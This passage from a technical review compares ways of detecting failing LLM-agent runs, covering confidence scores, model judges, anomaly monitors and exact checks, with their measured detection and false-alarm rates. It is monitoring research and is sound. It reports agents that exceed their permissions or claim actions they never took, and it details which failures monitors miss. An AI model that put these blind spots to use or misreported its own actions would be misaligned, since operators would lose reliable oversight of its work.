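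$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $a$ after the text $s$ once it has gone through reinforcement learning, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability from an earlier version. A token that is improbable under both versions no longer counts against the run. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, this score had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.87 with four open models. It requires the probabilities from both versions, which rules out most commercial models.

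The best way to combine steps depends on what this score is used for. Taking the highest token value in each step and averaging over the steps worked best for predicting whether a run would succeed. For picking the best of several attempts, averaging the tokens within each step and using the lowest step average worked better. The published figures use the best rule for each purpose, which makes the score look somewhat better than it should, but it also outperformed the other scores with a fixed rule.

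Other methods try to work out which earlier steps deserve more weight. SAUP, from 2025, multiplies each step's uncertainty by a weight for the agent's situation and takes the root mean square. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, instead link each step to the earlier steps it depends on, such as a tool result it uses or an action it repeats. Leaving out a term for drift from the goal, the uncertainty that step $t$ inherits is

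$$G_t = \frac{\sum_i w_{it} P_i}{\sum_i w_{it}},$$

where $P_i$ is the uncertainty of the earlier step $i$. The weight $w_{it}$ depends on the type and strength of the link and shrinks by 20% for each further step of distance. Suppose that the payment in run A depends on the lookup with a weight of 0.60 and on the policy check with a weight of 0.35. It then inherits an uncertainty of (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.10) / 0.95 ≈ 0.42, and the method adds a share of this to the payment's own 0.10. The doubt about the record thus reaches the step at which it can do harm.

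Averaged over three benchmarks, this method's AUROC was higher than the strongest rival's for each of six open models, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. With MiniMax-M2.7, the AUROC was 0.718 with the real links and 0.681 with random ones, so the links seem to help. The evidence on SAUP is mixed. On τ²-bench, Ma and colleagues found it better than plain entropy for five of the six models, but Bouchard and Chauhan's SAUP-like scores averaged at most 0.434, below the 0.53 they got from the last turn's probability. They had to adapt SAUP because their records lacked the separate reasoning text it uses.

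No rule has performed best across models and tasks, so an operator has to choose one using labelled runs of the same agent doing the same work. The operator then has to check the choice on separate runs, because with a few dozen combinations of score and rule and only 23 failures, the best combination will look good partly by luck.

### Confidence at the last step and half-way through

A run score is more useful if it gives a warning before the run ends. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early such a warning is possible, using five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models were run on three deep-research benchmarks, in which an agent searches the web and reads pages before it answers. BrowseComp (200 questions) covers hard-to-find facts, BrowseComp-zh (289 questions) is its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam (157 text-only questions)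 covers expert-level academic subjects. Each model made eight attempts at every question, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt, and wrote a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step.

To compare runs of different lengths, they cut off every run of at least 11 steps at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length, and tested how well the scores up to each point predicted the final result. At the end of the run, the last stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. At the half-way point, no score had a mean above 0.60, and even at 90% of the run, all were below 0.70.

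Confidence from earlier steps added nothing to the final step's confidence. Over all runs, including the short ones, the published AUROCs average 0.84 for the last step's confidence, 0.80 for the mean of the last three steps, 0.78 for the last five and 0.71 for the whole run. Halfway through a run, the best method of combining the confidences up to that point raised the AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five different scores did no better than stated confidence alone. Token probabilities were again erratic. On BrowseComp, mean perplexity had an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

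The effect on a threshold is severe. Li and colleagues report how many failures an alarm catches, and how many of the alarms are right, if it goes off whenever stated confidence is below 80% or 90%. About 62% of runs failed, so the formula for the share of alarms that are right also yields a rough false alarm rate:

| When the alarm can go off | Confidence below | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are right | False alarm rate (derived) |
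|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-way | 80% | 62% | 68% | 48% |
| Half-way | 90% | 96% | 64% | 88% |
| End of run | 80% | 46% | 95% | 4% |
| End of run | 90% | 76% | 88% | 17% |

At the half-way point, the 90% threshold flags nearly every run, whether it goes on to succeed or fail. Its alarms are right 64% of the time, compared with 62% for alarms on randomly chosen runs. Overconfidence is part of the problem, as the agents' mean confidence at that point was 77% but only 31% of the runs succeeded. But recalibrating would not help much, because it would not change how the runs rank by confidence.

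The limit of 0.60 applies to an average over models and to one family of scores. Stated confidence from the largest model, Kimi K2.6, had an AUROC of 0.67 halfway through the run. In a small extra experiment on BrowseComp, a second model read GLM-4.7's run so far and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Its halfway AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. By the end of the run, the second model's AUROC was 0.81, below the 0.93 for stated confidence.

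An operator also can't tell when a run is half-way through, because its length is unknown until it ends. The operator therefore has to act at a given step number, when some runs are nearly finished and others have barely begun.

### How far path switching explains the gap

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent has to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and 65%. It then switches to headmasters of Nobel laureates, and finally finds the right man by combining the two. The early confidence figures applied to searches that the agent soon abandoned, so they had little bearing on the final answer.

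The researchers searched the runs for 24 patterns of wording such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one such switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. In a check against 200 hand-labelled runs, nearly every switch the patterns found was real, but they missed about a quarter of the switches. The rank correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last switch in a run and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

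Hard questions could cause both the switching and the poor early scores. To test this, the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts at each one succeeded. On the hardest questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it. It rose from 0.54 to 0.82 on the middle group and from 0.57 to 0.77 on the easiest, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern.

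Time is harder to rule out as an explanation. A point five steps after the last switch is six steps closer to the end of the run than a point one step before the switch, and confidence might become more accurate near the end whether or not the agent switched. A better test would compare steps at the same distance from the end in runs with and without a late switch.

Comparisons between tasks give the account partial support. On TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, only half of the runs contained a switch, and the half-way AUROC of stated confidence was 0.66 to 0.78 for three models, compared with 0.58 to 0.59 for the same models on the deep-research benchmarks. But coding tasks also differ in other ways. Commands change files, so an early mistake may persist, whereas a useless web search only wastes time. Even fewer runs on Humanity's Last Exam (37%) contained a switch, yet GLM-4.7's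 half-way AUROC on that benchmark and BrowseComp-zh together averages only about 0.61. If switching were the only cause, one would expect a clearer improvement there.

The wording of the question may explain some of the rest. In the main experiment, the agent estimated how likely its next action was to retrieve relevant information, and an action can do that in a run that later fails. In two other versions, the agent estimated the chance that continuing on its current path would lead to the right answer. With the one model tested, these versions gave the same broad pattern of weak early scores and a late rise. But if an agent correctly judges its current path to be a dead end, then changes course and succeeds, its prediction still counts as wrong. In none of the three versions did the agent estimate its chance of eventually succeeding, allowing for changes of plan.

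Path switching therefore plausibly explains part of the gap. The frequency of switches is well documented, but the experiments do not show how much of the gap they cause. The measured result matters more to an operator than its cause, and that result holds for all five models on this kind of task.

### Weaker results in customer service

Stated confidence does much worse in some tests on τ²-bench. Ma and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.485 on the airline tasks and 0.523 on the retail tasks, both close to chance. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

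The model can't be the main reason, because they used Qwen3.5-27B, which is also one of the five models in *Last Step Matters*. In that paper, the model's final confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.855 on the deep-research benchmarks and 0.851 on TerminalBench.

Small samples explain some of the scatter. τ²-bench has only 50 airline tasks. If 13 of 50 runs fail, as happened with two of the models that Bouchard and Chauhan tested, a score with no information at all has an AUROC with a standard error of

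$$\sqrt{\frac{13 + 37 + 1}{12 \times 13 \times 37}} \approx 0.09.$$

Ma and colleagues' random baseline scored 0.441 on the airline tasks, where it would score 0.5 on a very large sample. With sampling errors of this size, the true value behind their 0.485 could easily be 0.6 but is very unlikely to be 0.85.

A reversed score would not explain the result either, since reversing it would only change the AUROC from 0.485 to 0.515. Sequence probability had AUROCs of 0.205 and 0.301 in the same test, low enough that the reversed score would look useful. But in the paper's main results, its AUROC is 0.547 with the same model on τ²-bench as a whole. The difference probably comes from a different way of combining steps or a different selection of tasks, and it is a good reason not to reverse a score based on one table.

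That leaves the task, and here the results of Bouchard and Chauhan help because they asked the same question of the same models in different settings. After the agent's last action, the model read the record of the run and judged whether it had succeeded. The probability it gave to "True" had these AUROCs:

| Tasks | Lowest of five models | Highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v4 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
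| τ²-bench telecoms | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| τ²-bench retail | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| τ²-bench airline | 0.23 | 0.66 |

So self-assessment can work in customer service, but it is harder there, and hardest on the airline tasks. A plausible reason is that the agent can't see everything that determines success. An airline run passes only if the database ends up exactly as the reference actions would leave it, and the simulated customer has instructions that the agent never sees. If the agent fails to find out one of the customer's wishes, nothing in its record may suggest a problem. A research agent can at least check its answer against the clues in the question.

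The accuracy of self-assessments also varies between models on the same tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of the airline tasks, but their self-assessments had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66. Scores that do well on one set of tasks can also fail on another. In tests by Oh, Li and colleagues, a token-probability score called Self-Certainty had an AUROC of 0.84 for Gemma4-4B on the airline tasks but 0.40 on the retail tasks.

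A refund agent is much more like these customer-service agents than like a web researcher, so the 0.85 figure is a poor guide to how well the refund agent's final confidence would work. Its operator would need to measure that on labelled refund runs.

### Consistency across repeated runs

Instead of scoring a run from its own steps, an operator can have the agent attempt the same task several times. One common measure is pass^k, the chance that $k$ independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does.) If task $t$ succeeds with probability $p_t$, then

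$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. With eight recorded attempts at a task, pass^4 is the share of all possible sets of four attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Six successes out of eight give 15 such sets out of 70, or 21%.

Agents with the same mean success rate can have different pass^k. If every refund request succeeds 80% of the time, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If half the requests always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, the mean is still 80%, but pass^4 is (1 + 0.6⁴)/2, or 56%. For a given mean, pass^k is lowest when all tasks have the same success rate, because raising one task's rate from that point adds more to pass^k than lowering another's by the same amount removes.

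Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency, for whether repeated attempts end the same way:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl[1 - 4\,\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)\bigr],$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$. A task contributes 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Three illustrative agents with the same mean success rate of 80% compare as follows:

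| Success rates | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 41% | 0.36 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 56% | 0.52 |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on one-fifth | 80% | 1.00 |

These differences affect how often a retry repairs a failure. When a run of the first agent fails, a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time. For the second agent the figure is 60%, because all its failures come from the less reliable half. For the third it is zero. Outcome consistency alone is a misleading measure of quality, since an agent that failed every task would also score 1.00. The score is also too high when there are few attempts. With four attempts per task, the first agent's expected score is 0.52 instead of 0.36, so comparisons between agents need the same number of attempts.

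Neither measure accounts for the agent's actions during a run, so Rabanser and colleagues also compare how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and in what order. The frequency measure is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The order measure counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. Bouchard and Chauhan add a simpler measure, the number of action types that two runs share divided by the number that occur in either.

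Take a refund run in which the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, pays and confirms. Compared with four illustrative variants, it scores:

| Variant | Shared action types | Frequencies | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy before looking up the order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Looks up the order twice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Arranges an exchange instead of paying | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
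| Pays $55 instead of $85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The order measure gives a harmless change of sequence a worse score than an unrequested exchange. All three measures fail to detect the wrong amount because they compare only the types of action, not the values the agent passes to its tools.

Even so, Bouchard and Chauhan found that agreement in actions was among the better predictors of failure when they compared each run with three further attempts. On the airline tasks, the measure of shared action types had an AUROC of 0.82 for gpt-oss-20b. When they had a separate model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome, the AUROC for Qwen3.5-9B was 0.87. Comparing only the agents' closing messages worked less well on average.

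Agreement across attempts is poor evidence of success when an agent repeats the same mistake. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 20% of the airline tasks, and the AUROC for shared action types was 0.22. It failed all four attempts on 31 of the 50 tasks, and its actions agreed about as much on those tasks as on tasks it sometimes solved. Agreement is more reliable when the agent usually succeeds.

The extra attempts do not always produce a better score. In *Last Step Matters*, scores based on eight complete attempts performed worse than a single attempt's final confidence on both BrowseComp sets. Some performed better on Humanity's Last Exam, where the entropy of the eight answers had an AUROC of 0.82 for GLM-4.7, compared with 0.74 for final confidence.

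### Scores that can trigger a repair

Pass^k and outcome consistency can't raise an alarm on a live run. Both need to know whether each attempt succeeded, and they describe the agent's behaviour over many tasks. They can still influence the system's design, for instance by identifying types of request that the agent should never handle alone. The other measures differ in how soon they are available:

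| Measure | What it needs | Use on a live run |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean, highest or latest step score | The steps so far | Alarm at any step |
| Final stated confidence | A run that is complete or about to finish | Hold back the output, retry or escalate |
| Agreement with other attempts | Several complete attempts | Alarm before the agent's actions take effect, if it can work in a copy of the system |
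| Outcome consistency and pass^k | Repeated attempts with known results | None |

Agreement between repeated runs is also hard to measure in customer service, because a real customer will not explain the same problem four times. Bouchard and Chauhan could repeat the entire conversation because their customer was a program. They also tried a version that needs no new conversation, keeping the record fixed and sampling the agent's next action five times at each step. With GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks, this version's AUROC was at most 0.588.

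Asking for confidence at the end of a run takes little compute and gives accurate results on research tasks, and a retry experiment by Li and colleagues supports restarting a run after it finishes rather than interrupting it. But their agents only searched and read, so waiting until the end did no damage. A refund agent will have sent the money by the end of its run, so the useful time to ask for its confidence is just before the payment, when it has gathered all its evidence and can still be stopped. None of these studies measured how well stated confidence works at that point.

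## Model judges, anomaly monitors and exact checks

Most of the scores described so far come from the agent's own model, but an operator can also run a detector outside the agent. The four main designs differ in the labelled data they need, and some have no threshold to set:

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | Labels needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | The request, some or all of the run, and instructions | A verdict with reasons, sometimes a confidence or a points total | None to run it, but labelled runs to measure its errors | Only for a confidence or points total |
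| Trained verifier | The steps so far | A chance of failure at each step | Successful and failing runs | Yes |
| Anomaly monitor | Step text, tool calls and errors | A distance from normal behaviour | Successful runs only | Yes |
| Exact check | Tool results, calls and the final answer | Pass or fail | None to run it, but labelled runs to test it | Usually none |

### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads a run and decides whether it went well. If it returns only yes or no, the operator has no threshold to set and can trade misses against false alarms only by rewording the prompt.

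*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated refund desk. A script that follows the procedure exactly produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones, each by making a single change to a correct run. Qwen2.5-14B judged all 400 runs in two ways, once given only the request and the final reply, and once given every step and told to check each one.

The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged 33% of the correct ones. Four of the six planted faults don't change the reply, so the judge received the same input with and without them. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct originals from the flag rate on their faulty copies, and the table gives this difference for the reply-only judge. The other columns, including the one for a set of eight hand-written rules, give the share of faulty runs caught.

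| Planted fault | Eight rules | Reply-only judge, difference | Judge that checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 0% | 0 points | 100% |
| Fetches the policy for an invented product | 100% | 0 points | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 0 points | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 100% | 0 points | 100% |
| Stops before acting or replying | 100% | 66 points | 96% |
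| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 16 points | 18% |

The step-checking judge raised no alarm on the 100 correct runs, but it could miss false claims in the reply. In one run the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which appears nowhere in the record, and the judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Results depended on the judge's instruction as well as the evidence it saw. When the same model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its difference on the four hidden faults averaged 69 points instead of 100. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its 99% detection rate doesn't show that it can tell faulty runs from correct ones.

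Planted faults were easier to catch than the agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi also had the 14B model handle 60 refund requests itself, and the rules and an outcome check found 13 failures, all early stops. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of the 13 and flagged 4 of the other 47 runs. Many of the failures it missed ended with a reply that read like a resolution, unlike any of the planted early stops.

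### Judging long runs

Judges do worse when spotting a failure requires comparing distant steps. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had exhausted its resources. They did poorly at judging whether it had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking every action across a long log.

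Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found a similar gap in *Catching One in Five*, which tested their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand on generated conversations. The automated gate for blocking bad runs flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had often detected the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, 114 of its notes described a fault in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of those notes under brand voice. No threshold on the judge's scores could have changed the result, because the gate didn't use them and failed a run only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken hard-coded rule.

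*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for long runs in which an agent operates a web browser. A model first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. A further pass checks for side effects nobody requested, such as an extra item in the cart. The judge returns a yes-or-no outcome and a process score, which is the points earned divided by the points available.

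A process score and an outcome verdict can disagree. Suppose a refund rubric gives 2 points for verifying the customer, 2 for finding the order, 4 for refunding the right amount and 2 for confirming. If the payment system is down, an agent that follows the procedure might still earn 10 out of 10 for process, because the outage was beyond its control, even though the customer gets no refund. A threshold on the process score would pass this run, so the outcome verdict is the one to use for catching failures.

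Two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, wrongly passed at least 45% and 22% of failed runs, compared with 1% to 8% for the new judge. The paper calls these errors false positives, but for failure detection they are misses. Rosset and colleagues credit the new judge's lower rate to its design as a whole, though the published versions also use different models: GPT-4o for WebVoyager, o4-mini for WebJudge and GPT-5.2 for the new judge. Developing the new judge took 32 rounds of revision against human labels, so building a judge may require many labels even if running it requires none.

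### How often judges are wrong

Dubey planned to combine a cheap monitor with a judge, assuming that the judge would detect 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 2%. Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts from labelled runs. It detected 55% of failures (95% interval 44% to 65%) with a false alarm rate of 5% (2% to 13%). At those measured rates, it would catch 110 of the refund agent's 200 failures in 1,000 requests instead of 180, and raise about 42 false alarms instead of 16. In the test, the judge caught all 21 runs that drifted from their goal but only 18% of those with corrupted content.

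Other judges err in the opposite direction. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge with human safety labels on 855 pairs of responses. Each pair answers the same request, once with the agent's stored memory and once without. On the responses written with memory, the judge missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones (17%). On those written without memory, it wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so an operator can't in general apply error rates measured on another agent.

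Many papers report how often a judge agrees with people. Like overall accuracy, this rate is misleading when one answer dominates. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes an automatic detector for whether an agent had verified its work. The human reviewer answered no for 75 of 81 runs. The detector's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.29, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

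On narrow questions, a model judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) asked a judge and two people whether an agent had noticed a faulty tool result. Kappa was 0.78 and 0.72 between the judge and each person, and 0.75 between the two people.

### Verifiers trained on labelled runs

A trained verifier is a model fitted to past runs with known results. After each step it reads the run so far and returns a probability of failure, which the operator compares with a threshold.

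The labels can apply to steps or to whole runs. Step labels mark each action as sound or faulty, which takes a lot of work. Run labels give every step the run's final result, which takes much less work but is noisier. For example, in the refund run that pays $55 instead of $85, the correct identity check is labeled a failure. Earlier work in mathematics, which Mohammadi summarizes, found that step labels train better verifiers.

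Dubey describes two verifiers from 2026 that work while the agent is running. PrefixGuard learns from final results and makes no language-model calls when deployed. AgentForesight outperforms Dubey's anomaly monitor on AFTraj-2K, but it needs a call to a 7-billion-parameter model after each step to audit the run.

The verifier needs failing runs, which are hard to collect from a reliable agent. If the refund agent fails in 2% of its runs, an operator has to label about 15,000 requests to get 300 real failures. Planting faults is faster, but the verifier then learns to detect the planted kinds, and real failures can be very different, as Mohammadi's early stops show.

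### Monitors fitted to successful runs

An anomaly monitor such as Dubey's needs no failing runs, because it scores how far each new step departs from successful ones. Dubey describes a step by 43 to 60 numbers, including a fixed numerical code for its text, the tool called, the length of the output and whether an error occurred. A small network predicts these numbers from the earlier steps, and the surprise at step $t$ is

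$$q_t = \max_d \left(\frac{\hat x_{t,d} - x_{t,d}}{\sigma_d}\right)^2,$$

where $x_{t,d}$ is the observed value of feature $d$, $\hat x_{t,d}$ is the prediction and $\sigma_d$ is the typical prediction error on successful runs. Dubey averages this over several networks and lets the surprise accumulate over the run before comparing it with the threshold. As an illustration, suppose the monitor expects an order record of 400 characters with a typical error of 100. A truncated record of 150 characters gives a surprise of 2.5², or 6.25.

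The monitor takes under a millisecond per step. Removing token probabilities from its inputs left its AUROC unchanged in four collections of runs, so it can also work with commercial models that don't provide them.

An anomaly monitor detects unusual runs, so it can flag a successful run that takes an odd route, and it misses failing runs that look ordinary. On ATBench, the monitor caught 51% of the runs in which the agent exceeded its permissions, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. Dubey added features that compare tool results with the queries behind them, which raised detection from 27% to 58% on 313 runs with planted content faults. The features had no effect when the corruption left the recorded text unchanged.

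### Exact checks

An exact check applies a rule written for the task. Dubey's three main checks recompute the agent's stated total from the tool results it received, confirm that the agent made every call the task requires, and test whether each tool result has a shape that the tool can validly return. For the refund agent, they would add up the item prices, look for the identity check and the payment among the calls, and reject an order record without a price field.

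Even together, these checks can miss the incomplete order record, because a $55 refund matches the one item listed and the agent made all the required calls. The shape check would fail only if the record were inconsistent, for example if it gave an item count of two but listed only one item.

Most exact checks have no threshold, but some have a hidden one, such as a tolerance for rounding or a minimum similarity between two names. The operator's main decision is how strict to make the rule. Mohammadi's rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 runs that skipped the policy lookup and raised no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. On runs by a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the other checks had passed.

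*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) documents the same problem in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks graded by test scripts. One annotator found 37 correct runs that the scripts had rejected, another found 35, and they agreed on 34. In one case, the agent put a new column in position D, but the script checked only column C. The scripts had not accepted any failed runs.

Mazumder and Lia also use exact rules for their main verdict and keep the judge as a secondary signal. But they plant a known fault in each run and choose a rule that checks for it, such as whether the agent presents India's 2011 census figure as current. The operator of a live agent doesn't know which fault to test for.

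### Checks and monitor on the same runs

Dubey compared the exact checks with the monitor on the same runs at two sampling temperatures:

| | Exact checks | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | 60%, or 96% with the check for required calls | 54% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65%, or 96% with the check for required calls | 40% |
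| False alarms, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the low-temperature runs, so those runs could not test them fairly. Dubey then tested the unchanged checks on 120 runs collected on new tasks. They caught 54% of the failures, or 93% with the check for required calls included, and raised no false alarms on 64 successful runs. They found all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of 8 failures that Dubey classed as hallucinated.

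With 0 false alarms in 63 successful runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%, the 95% upper bound. If each successful run independently has a chance $F$ of a false alarm, the chance of seeing none in 63 runs is $(1-F)^{63}$, which falls to 5% when $F$ is 4.6%. At that rate, checks on a refund agent with 980 successes and 20 failures would raise about 45 false alarms. If they caught 96% of the failures, they would also raise about 19 correct alarms, so fewer than a third of all alarms would be correct. Mohammadi gives a similar warning about the step-checking judge's result of 0 in 100.

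The result does show that the checks raised fewer false alarms than the monitor. The monitor was wrong in all 11 successful runs where the two disagreed. If both were equally prone to false alarms, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The evidence is much stronger for the shape check alone, which flagged none of 1,825 successful runs. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate is therefore about 0.16% for runs of the same sort.

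The detection rates may not apply to other settings. The study is a single-author preprint that used small open models and one inexpensive commercial model, mostly on constructed tasks. Many of the failures were errors in a total, which a check that recomputes totals will always catch. Such a check has much less to compute when an agent negotiates with a customer or writes a report.

### Which failures each detector misses

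Dubey reports results by kind of failure, mostly on planted faults. They show large gaps in what both the monitor and the checks detect. The ranges cover different collections of runs.

| Kind of failure | Monitor | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping silently | Missed | Check for an empty final step: 7 of 7 |
| Looping | 48% to 100% | Shape check: 44% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17% to 100% | Shape check: 0% |
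| Drifting abruptly from the goal | 66% to 86% in four of five collections | Shape check: 0% |
| Absorbing corrupted content | 0% to 20% for off-topic documents, 5% to 50% for malformed data | Shape check: 46% |
| Inventing a figure | 1 of 3 | Recomputed total: 26 of 26 |
| Passing on a wrong but plausible value | Missed | Missed without an outside source |

The 26 invented figures came from runs in which Dubey deliberately provoked the agent into making things up. The monitor also misses slow drift, because each step differs only slightly from the one before.

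A judge could fill some of these gaps, particularly drift, where Gemini caught every case. It is less clear whether a judge would help with corrupted content. In the collection Dubey used to test the judge, the monitor caught all the runs with corrupted content and the judge caught only 18%, but the monitor did far worse on similar faults elsewhere. A trained verifier's blind spots vary with its training runs, because it will tend to miss faults that were rare or absent in them.

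### Letting any detector raise the alarm

The simplest way to combine detectors is to act when any of them raises an alarm. This catches more failures, but the false alarms add up too. With false alarm rates $F_1, \ldots, F_n$, the combined rate lies between the largest of them and their sum. If the detectors make their errors independently, it is

$$F = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - F_i),$$

and the same formula gives the combined detection rate. As an illustration, suppose the refund agent's operator has detectors with roughly the rates that Dubey measured: 60% and 0% for the exact checks, 55% and 5% for the judge, and 54% and 17% for the monitor.

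| Detectors in use | Failures caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| Checks and judge | 164 | 40 | 80% |
| Checks, judge and monitor | 183 | 169 | 52% |

Adding the monitor catches 19 more failures but raises 129 more false alarms. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at or below 5%, an operator can set thresholds so that the detectors' individual rates add up to 5%, for example 2% for the judge and 3% for the monitor. The combined rate then stays within 5% even if the detectors' errors are not independent.

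Assuming that detectors miss failures independently usually overstates the gain from combining them, because they tend to miss the same failures. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that measures how far each step lies from the average successful step. Of 1,002 planted failures, one caught 645 and the other 429. Independent detectors with those rates would together catch about 798, but these two together caught 702.

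Judges share errors as well. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best of 30 judges was right 90.9% of the time, and at least four of five judging methods got some of the same runs wrong. In Mohammadi's tests, a majority vote over three samples from one judge tripled the cost with no measurable gain. Flagging a run if any of the three samples flagged it raised detection of invented promises from 16% to 36%, but also raised false alarms from 1 to 2 per 100 correct runs. At a 5% failure rate, this rule would lower the share of alarms that are right from 82% to 70%.

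A large toolkit makes the problem obvious. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFixer*, describe fifteen failure-detection tools built at IBM for a system in which several agents work together:

| What the tools examine | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the input fits the system prompt's schema, instructions and format | 3 | Judge |
| Contradictions, poor examples and missing cases in the system prompt | 4 | Judge |
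| Whether the output fits the schema, instructions and format | 3 | Judge |
| Odd characters and excessive repetition | 2 | Rules |
| Python syntax | 1 | Rules |
| Facts that change between input and output | 1 | Rules |
| Mismatch between stated reasoning and action | 1 | Judge |

Nearly all of the tools return only a yes or no; the last one also gives a severity from 0 to 1. If each tool had a 5% false alarm rate and false alarms were independent, at least one tool would flag 54% of faultless outputs. In practice, the tools reported issues at rates of 64% to 88%, and Mulian and colleagues note that many of these issues, especially minor ones, did not make the task fail. They do not report detection or false alarm rates measured against labelled runs.

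The tools helped engineers improve the prompts, as intended, but they would need a filter to serve as triggers for repair. The four that read only the system prompt give the same result for every run with that prompt, so they can't separate failing runs from successful ones. Syntax errors and schema violations, which Mulian and colleagues classify as critical, would be more sensible triggers.

### Screening before the judge

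Running a judge on every step takes a lot of compute, so an operator can run a lighter detector first and call the judge only on what it flags. An alarm is then raised only if both flag a failure. With the refund detector that catches 80% of failures at a 10% false alarm rate, the judge checks 240 runs instead of 1,000. If the judge detects 55% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes, independently of the detector, it confirms 88 of the 160 real failures and only 4 of the 80 false alarms. About 96% of the final alarms are correct, but the detection rate drops from 80% to 44%.

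Dubey simulated such a system on artificial step data. With the assumed judge, the screen kept 82% of the detection achieved by judging every step, using 8% of the calls. With the measured judge, it kept only 43%, using 6% of the calls. This is probably because a judge that reads every step gets several chances to notice a failure, while one behind a screen gets few, so each miss is more likely to leave the failure undetected.

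Dubey's finding that the judge and the monitor miss different kinds of failure is also an argument against this arrangement. If the monitor screens outputs before the judge sees them, the system catches only the failures that both can detect. To catch failures that only one of them detects, the operator has to let either one raise an alarm and accept more false alarms.

### Weighing signals together

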